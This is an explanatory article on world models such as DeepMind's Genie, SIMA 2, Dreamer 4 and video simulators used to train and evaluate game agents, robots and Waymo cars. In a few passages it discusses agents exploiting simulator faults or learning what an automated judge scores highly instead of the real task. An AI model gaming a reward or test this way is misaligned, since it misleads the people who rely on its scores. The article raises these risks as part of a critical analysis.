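However, the two records can disagree. If the log has the harbour gate closed and Genie draws it open, the system must work out whether someone opened it, the log is out of date, or the picture has drifted. Developers would also need a way to translate between a list of objects and the network's internal representation of a scene, in both directions and many times a minute. And a list can contain only what its designers thought to include. Spray and smoke are harder to list than boats, and much of Genie's appeal is that it can handle things nobody has listed.

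Kulkarni's former company used explicit 3D meshes, but the lab has not described any object list, mesh or physics engine inside Genie 4. Current evidence suggests that the hybrid part is language models guiding a video model.

Wu and colleagues provide a useful five-level scale for placing such a system among visual generators. At the fourth level, an external controller directs the generator over several passes. The fifth also requires the output to rest on physical and causal knowledge. Flash brings Genie 4 close to the fourth level. DeepMind's statement about Omni is a claim to part of the fifth, but "appearance and behavior" is a weaker phrase than "causal knowledge", and the lab has not published a test of either.

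### Is Gemini becoming a world model?

In 2025, Hassabis proposed turning Gemini into a world model that could plan by simulating parts of the world. Genie 4 mostly does the reverse, using Gemini's thinking to improve the simulation, though Flash also uses the generated frames to check and revise its plan for the scene. The lab has not shown that trying something out in Genie first helps Gemini give better answers or choose better actions in the real world.

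There are two reasons not to dismiss the idea. First, Flash must already contain some information about storms to put the clouds before the rain, so it has a kind of internal world model, expressed in words. Second, Omni belongs to the Gemini family, so if it supplies Genie's ability to simulate how water and people behave, a Gemini model has learned to predict the physical world in pictures, much as Hassabis wanted. But Gemini is a brand covering several models, and what Omni has learned is not automatically available to Flash.

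The Veo study suggests why combining Gemini with a video model might be worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes written as text, but fell behind on nine-by-nine mazes and generally struggled when it was given the maze as an image. Wiedemer and colleagues call Veo's frame-by-frame solutions a "chain of frames" and compare them to the written steps language models use to reason. A Gemini model that could sketch a problem as video and read off the answer might do better than either model alone. DeepMind has not reported an experiment that tests this, such as giving Gemini the same physical problems with and without access to Genie.

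For now, Genie 4 is better described as a language model supervising a separate simulator. That could change quickly if the lab merged the two models, and Omni may be a step in that direction. Until then, improvements to Gemini could make Genie's worlds easier to direct without making their physics more accurate.

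## Do agents learn useful skills inside generated worlds?

The Genie team builds simulators because it thinks agents need more places to practise. To see what would count as evidence, suppose researchers generate a copy of the robot's two rooms, including the sticking door. They can *test* the robot there by watching what it does without changing its policy, or *train* it there by updating its policy after each attempt. After training, they can measure *transfer* by comparing the robot's performance at the real door with that of a robot that never practised in the generated rooms.

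The most important question is whether skills learned in a generated world transfer to the real one. A robot might get very good at opening a generated door by learning something false about real doors, such as that they always open on the third push. Improvement on other generated doors shows some transfer, but it is a much weaker result than improvement on real ones.

The announcements of Genie 2 and Genie 3 describe only tests of agents, not training. Besides the test with two coloured doors, Parker-Holder and colleagues showed SIMA guiding a knight through one of three archways in a Genie 2 world, following instructions such as "Go where the plants are". They also sent SIMA behind a house to check whether the simulated scene stayed consistent. They published clips but no success rates. In the Genie 3 trial, SIMA again pursued goals without learning from its attempts.

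### An imitator that never entered a generated world

The CoinRun experiment in the first Genie paper trained a policy, but not in a generated world. The policy learned by copying videos of an expert AI agent, with the help of Genie's latent action model but not the part of Genie that generates worlds.

Bruce and colleagues tested the policy on 100 levels, repeated the experiment five times, and used both an easy and a hard version of the game. The policy's success shows that action labels learned from internet video are useful in a new game, which could make far more video usable for training agents. This is not evidence that practice in Genie's worlds is useful, and the team wrote that it had "only briefly touched upon" using Genie to train agents.

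### What SIMA 2 learned from ordinary games

Google DeepMind (2024) designed the first SIMA agent, SIMA 1, to follow instructions in many games rather than to achieve high scores. It turned the current screen image and a short instruction into key presses and mouse movements. It learned more than 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. But it had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, and it couldn't reply to the user.

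SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, with further training on gameplay. According to the technical report, the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent receives 720p frames from the screen, the user's instruction, and a record of its own recent reasoning and replies. It has no access to the game's internal data. The agent produces text, which a simple program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. It can also use the text to reason or to talk to the user. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one.

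Most of the training data was recorded human play. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so each instruction came before the action it described. Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of recordings. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with outcomes a program could check. All the training took place in ten hand-built environments: three research simulators and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Goat Simulator 3*.

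In those ten environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), notes that SIMA 1 faced much harder tests here than in its 2024 evaluation. The comparison makes the gap between SIMA 2 and humans look slightly smaller than it is, because some tasks had a three-second time limit and people lost time to inattention and technical delays. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat and gathering resources.

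Gemini's general knowledge alone doesn't explain this performance. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 percent of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 percent. This supports the Genie team's premise that agents need practice at acting, though it doesn't settle whether generated worlds are a good place to get it. However, training Flash-Lite into SIMA 2 lowered its scores by 8.4 percent on a coding test, 15.4 percent on mathematics and 19.5 percent on science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but losing nearly a fifth of the science score seems fairly serious for a system meant to become more general.

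SIMA 2 also did better than SIMA 1 in games it had never played. It beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a collection of *Minecraft* tasks. It succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 types of *Minecraft* task, compared with two for SIMA 1. The tasks were not easy. On a selection of them, people new to the games succeeded on about 19 percent of their first attempts in *Minecraft* and 32 percent in *ASKA*. *ASKA* is the cleaner test because it came out only in 2024, and Gemini's training data probably includes far less about it than about *Minecraft*.

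Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. According to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he described playing in real time from pictures alone as "hard mode".

### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Recorded human play is expensive, and nobody has recorded any for a world that Genie invented a minute ago. The SIMA Team therefore built a loop in which the agent learns without demonstrations:

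1. One Gemini model looks at the scene and proposes a task that the agent can probably complete from where it is.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. Its instructions tell it to reward finishing the task and to mark down unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score join a store of experience, and SIMA 2 trains on that store before trying again.

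The team first tried the loop in *ASKA*, starting with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed all of them, with a higher average score than people who had played *ASKA* for several hours. But the model that gave these scores was also used to train the agent, so part of the improvement could come from SIMA 2 learning what that model scores highly.

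A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, is more convincing. Afterwards, the team manually instructed the agent to work through *ASKA*'s technology tree, the sequence of things a player must build to progress. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine what a player can build, so this result did not depend on Gemini's assessment. The loop can evidently teach real skills, at least in a game made by people.

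### What happened in the Genie 3 worlds

The SIMA Team then ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3. They trained the agent in photorealistic urban worlds and tested it in photorealistic natural ones, though the text of the report doesn't give the number of either. The tasks were mostly about navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store during training or reaching a red mushroom during testing.

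SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks, Gemini scored the attempts, and the agent trained on the results. After training, its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained version also beat the original on most of the natural tasks, which it had not practised.

This was training, with mild transfer, and it went beyond anything in the Genie announcements. The SIMA Team's phrase, "first preliminary working example", describes it more accurately than "a major milestone", the phrase in Google DeepMind's announcement.

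The improvement in forests is weaker evidence than it looks, because after leaving the city the agent was still in Genie 3 with the same controls, and apparently the same Gemini model still scored it. The agent might have learned how far one key press moves it in Genie 3, or learned to walk straight at its target because the scoring rewards directness. Either lesson would help in any Genie 3 world but might be useless in *ASKA*. The original SIMA 2 had never trained in a Genie world, so it had many such things to learn.

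The team could have tested this by returning the trained agent to *ASKA* or *Minecraft*, which it already had set up, but it reports no such result. It also reports no comparison with an agent given the same amount of extra practice in ordinary games, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from Genie's variety and how much from practice with feedback, which had already worked in *ASKA*.

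DeepMind may have done this work since. But on the Genie 4 page, published almost a year later, Hadsell and colleagues mention SIMA only as an example of an agent that could learn in generated worlds. At that time the lab's website still featured SIMA 2 among its latest breakthroughs. A clear transfer result would have been the best support for the page's claim about AGI, so its absence is weak evidence that the lab didn't have one.

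### Dreamer 4 and the diamonds

In September 2025, two months before SIMA 2, another group at DeepMind reported a better transfer result with a much narrower simulator. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that practises *Minecraft* inside a learned imitation of the game. To get a diamond in *Minecraft*, a player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

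Dreamer 4 learned in three phases. It first learned to predict *Minecraft* video from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had paid people to record, along with their actions. It then learned to copy the players and to predict rewards. In the third phase, it practised inside its own predictions, with no access to the game. The team then tested it in 1,000 one-hour games of the real *Minecraft*, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item.

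| Item | Dreamer 4 | World model and imitation | Gemma 3 | Imitation | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
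| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. The "imitation" agent learns from scratch to copy the recorded players. The "Gemma 3" agent also copies them but starts from Google's open model for text and images. "World model and imitation" is Dreamer 4 after its first two training phases, before any practice.

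The first two columns of figures therefore show that practising in the simulator made no real difference to the easy items, but raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 percent and cut the average time to get one from 17 minutes to about 13. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 games, while the version without simulator practice found none. If both versions were equally likely to find diamonds, the chance of Dreamer 4 finding all seven would be 1 in 128, so the difference is probably real, although 0.7 percent is still a very low success rate.

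Much of the improvement came before practice began. Learning to predict video raised the success rate for stone pickaxes from 53.8 to 89.4 percent, and practice then added less than one percentage point. In this experiment, the agent's predictive knowledge helped at least as much as having a place to practise, except in obtaining diamonds. This result fits Hassabis's argument for world models better than the Genie team's.

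The researchers also helped Dreamer 4 plan by writing a list of 25 steps for it to follow during the test, beginning with mining ten logs and crafting 20 planks. The version that had not yet practised got an iron pickaxe in 16.9 percent of games when it was told which task to work on, but in only 0.1 percent when it wasn't.

Practice in the real game still seems to work better where possible. All the *Minecraft* agents that Hafner and colleagues trained with the previous Dreamer found diamonds within about 1,400 hours of live play. That result isn't directly comparable with Dreamer 4's, because the earlier agents had simplified crafting controls and could read their inventory. Dreamer 4's method is meant for agents that shouldn't practise live while half-trained, such as a robot that might break something.

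### Could the same method work for many worlds?

Dreamer 4 trained in a simulation of one existing game, built from recordings of people playing it, whereas Genie is supposed to supply worlds that nobody has recorded. Another experiment by the Dreamer 4 team makes this gap look smaller. The team trained the simulator on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 of them. On one measure of how accurately the simulator responded to actions, it got 85 percent of the benefit of having every action, and on another, it got all of the benefit.

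The simulator could even apply actions in places where it had never seen them used. When its action data came only from *Minecraft*'s ordinary landscape, the model still got about 76 to 80 percent of the benefit in the game's two other realms, which look nothing like that landscape. Developers might therefore build a simulator mostly from ordinary video, plus a small amount of data with actions. However, *Minecraft*'s controls do much the same thing in every realm, whereas those of a robot arm and a car have less in common.

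The Dreamer 4 team wrote that general simulators such as Genie 3 still struggle with the precise physics of object interactions, "limiting their usefulness for training successful agents". They couldn't compare Dreamer 4 directly with Genie 3, because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. They did have a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several *Minecraft* simulators. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's simulator and five in the larger version of Oasis, which tended to add big structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

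Dreamer 4's simulator remembers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change. An agent trained in it still improved at the real game, so a simulator can be useful despite these flaws.

### Where do the rewards come from?

An agent can't learn from practice unless it knows whether it has succeeded. In a research simulator, a program can look up whether the agent has, for example, lifted a cube. In most commercial games it can't, but it can read messages on the screen. The SIMA Team also had groups of five people judge whether the agent had succeeded in some videos. Dreamer 4 learned its rewards from the game's record of events, which OpenAI's recordings included.

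None of this works in a Genie world, because Genie has no variable that records whether the agent is holding the lollipop and no game designer has written a message to confirm it. The judge has to work from the images, as Gemini did for SIMA 2. The SIMA Team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos, but the report gives no error rate.

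Even a small error rate matters when tasks are hard. Suppose the judge recognises every real success but also passes 5 percent of failures. If the agent succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts, about one in six passed attempts is a failure. If it succeeds in 1 percent, about five in six are. An agent trained on the passed attempts would then learn mostly from failures, and the problem would be worst on the difficult new tasks that a long curriculum should contain.

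Asking for achievable tasks, as the SIMA Team's task setter does, reduces this problem. It also limits how quickly the tasks can get harder.

### When the agent finds the simulator's mistakes

Rewards can mislead even when the judge is right about what it sees, because the simulator may have shown something impossible. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited exactly this kind of fault in its dream. The Dreamer 4 team took several precautions against it, one of them in the quantity that the agent minimises while practising:

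L = ½ · mean₋[ln π(a | s)] − ½ · mean₊[ln π(a | s)] + 0.3 · mean[KL(π ‖ π_human)]

Here π is the agent's policy, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. The average mean₊ covers imagined moments that turned out at least as well as the agent expected, and mean₋ covers those that turned out worse. The first two terms therefore make actions that went well more likely and actions that went badly less likely. In the third term, π_human is the policy that copied human players, and KL measures how far the agent has moved away from it. This term penalises the agent for behaving in ways that people don't, where the simulator is also least reliable because it has no recordings of such behaviour to learn from.

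The team also tried to keep the simulator from predicting success too often. Half of the clips in the second phase showed players succeeding at a task, so the team trained the simulator's predictions on the other half, a random sample of all play.

They also kept the agent's task out of the simulator's inputs. Otherwise, when the task was to get a diamond, the simulator might have started to predict diamonds.

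Genie may be vulnerable to this last problem. Its worlds can start from a text description, and it generates whatever lies outside the agent's view. If the description mentions a candy store, lollipops are likely to appear wherever the agent looks. An agent could then learn to turn on the spot until one appears. This would score well in Genie 3 but be a poor way to search a real shop. There is no evidence that SIMA 2 did this, but the SIMA Team doesn't report checking for it and describes no safeguards for Genie 3 like those in Dreamer 4. The risk could be larger with Genie 4, since a Gemini model can specify what should happen next in the simulation.

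### How unlimited is the curriculum?

Parker-Holder and Fruchter justify the stepping-stone claim by saying that world models let agents train in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". This is close to true of scenery, because Genie can keep generating settings such as candy stores and forests as long as there is computing power to run it.

The range of skills is much narrower. In the one published training experiment, the agent mainly learned to walk to things. Genie 3 allowed few actions, so there was little else to practise. Its sessions also lasted only minutes, while an expert Minecraft player needs 20 minutes to get a diamond. Dreamer 4 avoids this time limit by practising in short stretches that start from recorded moments at every stage of the game, while another part of the network estimates later rewards. Researchers could similarly start Genie from pictures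 of half-finished tasks, but a picture wouldn't show what the player is carrying or has already done.

Computing power is another limit. The Dreamer 4 team notes that general simulators often need many chips to run one scene in real time. Its own simulator runs at 21 frames per second on one chip.

Some of what SIMA 2 learned in Genie 3 would probably carry over to other environments, since recognising a distant object and walking to it is much the same problem in most of them. The size of the effect is unknown. The lab could measure it by training two copies of SIMA 2 for the same number of hours, one in Genie worlds and one in existing games, then comparing their performance in a game that neither has played, scored by that game's own rules.

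## Are generated worlds accurate enough to test robots and cars?

A simulator can be less accurate if it is used to test a policy rather than train one. A policy under test can't learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and the developer may only want to know which of two policies is better. DeepMind has good evidence that an adapted version of Veo can show this for short tabletop tasks. The lab has published no such evidence for Genie, and Waymo has published none for the driving simulator it built on Genie 3.

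### The right order from the wrong numbers

Developers want simulators because testing on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. People also can't return every object to exactly the same place between trials, so the conditions always differ slightly from one policy's test to the next.

Suppose a developer has three policies for the robot with the sticking door and tries them in two simulators. These are the invented success rates:

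| Policy | Real door | Harsh simulator | Close simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 58% |

The harsh simulator's scores are about 27 percentage points too low on average, but they rank the policies correctly, so a developer who can keep only two would correctly drop C. The close simulator's scores are off by only five points on average, but they rank C above B, so the developer would drop B by mistake.

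The developer can also correct consistent errors. If the developer tests A and C at the real door, the gap between them is 30 points, compared with 25 in the harsh simulator, so each simulated point corresponds to 1.2 real points. B's simulated 35 percent then converts to 62 percent, close to its true 60.

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement, which the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains. The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. It is almost exactly 1 for the harsh simulator and 0.90 for the close one. So a correlation that sounds high can go with a wrong ranking. The other measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks for such mistakes directly:

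MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

Here n is the number of policies and R is a policy's real success rate. For each policy i, the maximum covers the policies j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i, and it is zero if there are none. For the close simulator, A contributes 0 and B and C contribute 0.10 each, so the MMRV is about 0.07. For the harsh simulator, the MMRV is 0.

A developer can rank policies correctly without knowing whether the best one is good enough to use. If the job required 75 percent success, a developer relying on the harsh simulator's uncorrected scores would wrongly reject A.

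### Eight robot policies inside Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison, made at DeepMind. The researchers trained Veo 2 further on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Given a picture of the scene and a list of positions the robot's arms will move through, the adapted model generates the frames that should follow.

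The robot has two arms and four cameras, one looking down, one at the side and one on each wrist. A single camera can miss something important, such as an object hidden behind a gripper, so the team tiled the four views into one frame and trained Veo to generate them together.

During a test, the policy receives the four camera views and a written instruction, then outputs one second of movement. Veo generates what the cameras would record, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movements. The episode ends after eight seconds, and a person watches the clip and marks it as a success or a failure.

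The team tested eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a policy that runs on a single graphics processor. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were in Spanish, and others had typing errors, such as a request to put "the brwn bar into the top pckt of the lnch bag". The study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots, counting a later experiment on altered scenes.

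Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its scores correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. Its predicted success rates were too low, as in the harsh simulator above. The result is more useful because the policies were versions of one system. Developers spend much of their time comparing such versions, which is harder than telling a good robot from a very poor one. However, the scenes were similar to those in the training data, and DeepMind tested its own simulator on its own policies.

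To create less familiar scenes, the team edited the overhead picture with Nano Banana and used another adapted copy of Veo 2 to generate the other three views. Each edit added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy or a large soft toy, or replaced the object the robot had to handle with an unfamiliar one. The team then recreated the scenes with real props and tested five of the policies.

For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the toys would lower performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The real results broadly matched, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. If that correlation rests on one point for each kind of change, it is weak evidence, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 14 percent of the time. Veo also predicted differences between policies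 well when the change was a cloth or a toy. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did badly, so there was little difference between them to rank them by.

The clips showed how the policy failed, which a success rate doesn't show. When the team told the robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object. Many of the failures with new objects were like this, so the developers could see that the policy needed more practice at following instructions.

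### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Simulation is most attractive where a real trial could hurt someone. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained a hazard and paired them with instructions whose safe interpretation depended on the scene. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove cases where the picture or the instruction alone was enough to identify the safe action. They also avoided obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on electronics, because a filter could block those without simulation.

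In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand that was near the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

This shows that the simulator can find real hazards before anyone is at risk. But the paper gives examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how many simulated hazards would be false alarms or how many real ones the search would miss. Missed hazards are the bigger problem because developers can check an alarm with a careful real trial, but they have no reason to investigate a scene in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

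Veo was least accurate where objects touched, especially small ones. In one clip, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Such errors could explain the low predicted success rates, if they turned successes into failures more often than the reverse. They also make it harder to extend the ranking result beyond the tasks tested, which involved picking things up and putting them down. The study is weak evidence about jobs like tightening a screw, where success depends on small forces that a camera barely records. The team also said it had not yet managed to generate consistent views for a minute or more.

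### Do other video simulators predict real results?

Several groups outside DeepMind reported in 2026 that results in generated worlds closely matched results on real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 using an automated judge instead of human scorers. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on the same 90 sessions, for 540 evaluations in all, and reported a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002.

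The test in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* was easier than DeepMind's in one respect. The simulator received the first image and the sequence of actions the policy had produced in that session, so the policy never had to respond to generated frames, and a faulty frame couldn't lead it into a mistake. The actions may also have revealed the result, since a robot that reaches for the same cup twice probably missed it the first time.

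*PlayWorld* (2026) reported a lower correlation, 0.877, across 18 policies with a wide range of success rates. Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, because each policy had only 20 real trials. A policy with a true success rate of 50 percent would score below 40 or above 60 percent in about a quarter of such tests, and even a perfect simulator would then disagree with the measured result.

The errors in these other simulators often go the opposite way from Veo's. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies in two simulators, and both simulators made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary video simulators tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. The line that best fitted their scores was

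simulated rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087.

A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would score about 91 percent, while one that succeeds 10 percent of the time would score about 18 percent. The bias is worst for bad policies, so a developer testing good ones might not notice it. Additional training on what happens when the robot acts differently cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. However, the "true" rates in *DreamTrue* came from a conventional physics simulator, so success rates on real robots could still differ from those in both the simulator and the generated world.

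Another test gave simulators prompts altered so that the task should fail. According to *MiraBench* (2026), the robot simulator DreamDojo-2B still showed success in 60.0 percent of clips, and the video model Happy Horse did so in 37.9 percent. Wan2.1-14B, another video model, never did. Each figure comes from only about 30 clips, so Wan's true rate could be as high as 10 percent. But the gap between the models is too large to be due to chance, so developers can't apply one standard correction to every video simulator. A likely cause of the false successes is that many robot recordings show people doing a task properly, which leaves a model with few failures to learn from.

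A video model can produce attractive pictures and still simulate a robot's actions inaccurately. Ma and colleagues compared seven video models using 324,000 generated segments, which they joined into complete attempts of roughly 20 to 30 segments each. People scored the attempts mainly on whether they succeeded or failed as a real robot did. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45), partly because a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but doesn't respond to the robot's actions. Keeping objects recognisable from frame to frame was a much better sign of a high score, with a correlation of 0.88. That correlation is partly due to the scoring method, which also gave credit for visual quality.

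How the actions were fed into the model also mattered. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. A model that received no actions scored 0.158. Supplying the actions through the network's attention layers, as is often done with text prompts, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the arm's intended position as a map aligned with the image raised it to 0.353. Ma and colleagues used these lessons to build a simulator, so they had an interest in the outcome. They still name excessive optimism about failures involving contact as a problem to solve.

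Running a simulator faster can make it rank robot policies incorrectly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks in simulators. When some of the simulators had only two steps to remove the noise from each prediction, they ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Simulators designed to make their compressed frames easier to predict over time kept the right order. A developer comparing policies can often run the simulator slowly, but Genie has little time per frame because it is designed to run in real time.

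A simulator that ranks current policies correctly may also misjudge new ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may reach situations the simulator handles badly, or benefit from one of its faults. This is more likely when a developer tries hundreds of policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, because that policy may be the one that gains most from the faults, even if none of them trained in the simulator. Regular trials on real robots would catch these errors.

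None of these tests used Genie, and no outside group appears to have tested DeepMind's adapted Veo. The evidence that video simulators can rank robot policies is strong, but most of it comes from people testing simulators they built.

### Elephants and tornadoes at Waymo

For cars, the most useful scenes to simulate are often ones that nobody has recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, described in *The Waymo World Model*. Its cars had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but they had rarely encountered events such as tornadoes. Most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own recordings. Waymo wanted to use what Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos.

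Waymo's cars rely on cameras and lidar, which measures the distance to points all around the car by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Genie 3 produces only video, so Waymo trained it further to generate both the camera images and the three-dimensional lidar readings that the car's sensors would record. The announcement doesn't give the network's design or the amount of driving data used for this training.

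The published examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, moving other road users and traffic signals, or describing new weather and events in words.

Engineers can change how the car drives to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of giving way. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because the cameras never recorded what the car would see there. Waymo's model fills in the missing parts. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with simulated lidar, and a version that needs less computing power runs longer scenes.

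Waymo published no measurements of accuracy, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contains no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo may well have tested the model internally. Its cars record camera and lidar data together, so it could have the model generate lidar data for an ordinary drive using only the camera images, then compare the output with the recorded lidar. It could also check whether its driving software makes the same decisions in a recorded drive and in a generated copy.

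That would be good evidence for ordinary streets, but weaker for elephants. The model has to infer an elephant's lidar readings from videos of elephants and lidar recordings of other things. An error there could matter if the driving software relies on lidar to judge the animal's distance. Simulated people may also behave unrealistically. Moving people were among the things Genie still couldn't simulate, according to *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with Genie researchers. Waymo's additional training may have fixed this for pedestrians, but its announcement gives no figures.

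The accuracy a simulator needs depends on what is being tested. Testing whether a car detects an elephant and stops requires a believable elephant, but how its feet press on the road hardly matters. Testing whether the car can drive safely through floodwater requires correct physics of water and tyres.

Estimating the risk of a crash is harder still, because crashes are rare. Suppose a car would crash in one of every 100,000 encounters of a certain kind on real roads, and the simulator wrongly adds a crash in one of every 1,000. Then about 100 of every 101 simulated crashes would be false. Engineers could still review the crashes one by one and find the real weakness, much as Choromanski and colleagues did with the laptop and scissors. But they couldn't use the simulated crash rate to decide that the car was safe.

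### A robot plan in Genie 4

DeepMind's robotics demonstration for Genie 4 is at an earlier stage than either Veo's test or Waymo's simulator. In the demonstration, Genie follows captions from Gemini 4 Argon. Hadsell and colleagues describe it as an exploration of early applications and give no success rate or comparison with a real robot.

It shows that Genie 4 can follow a sequence of robot instructions during a live session, but it doesn't yet test a robot policy. In the Veo study, the policy supplied exact arm positions, so the simulated gripper could miss a cup if the policy aimed two centimetres to the left. A caption such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how the arm should move, so Genie can generate a successful grasp even if every available policy would have missed. Given what Ma and colleagues found about how actions enter a model, captions alone are unlikely to be precise enough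 to test a policy.

The most useful test would check whether plans that fail on a real robot, such as putting a spoon in a drawer without opening it first, also fail in Genie.

A demonstration from two weeks earlier also leaves the simulator's accuracy in doubt. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Argon steering robot hands inside Gemini Omni to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word "ARGON". Across 33 steps, Argon wrote prompts, inspected the resulting frames, and revised the next prompt. But its instructions told it to state which areas became empty after an object moved. This would be unnecessary if Omni reliably cleared an object's old position, so Omni may have been leaving copies of tiles behind.

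Rao also describes a task in which Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, which had to step on the pedal of a rubbish bin and drop drink cans inside. Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, and practised balancing on three legs there before Spot tried the real pedal. Using MuJoCo makes sense because staying upright on three legs depends on weight and contact forces, which MuJoCo calculates and Genie has to infer from video. However, one example doesn't establish a general preference for MuJoCo over Genie.

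## Does AGI require a world simulator?

The claim that AGI needs world models combines two claims. The first is that any sufficiently general agent must have an internal world model. The second is that developers need a separate world simulator, such as Genie, to build such an agent. For the robot with the sticking door, the first claim is about what the robot has to know, and the second is about whether someone has to generate a copy of its rooms for it to practise in. DeepMind researchers have proved a theorem that supports the first claim but not the second.

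### What a general agent has to know

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent that keeps sensing its surroundings and reacting to them doesn't need to represent them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to show that this can't be true of an agent that handles many long tasks.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always observes the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) never change. The agent chooses each action deterministically from the goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach room B, then return to room A", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

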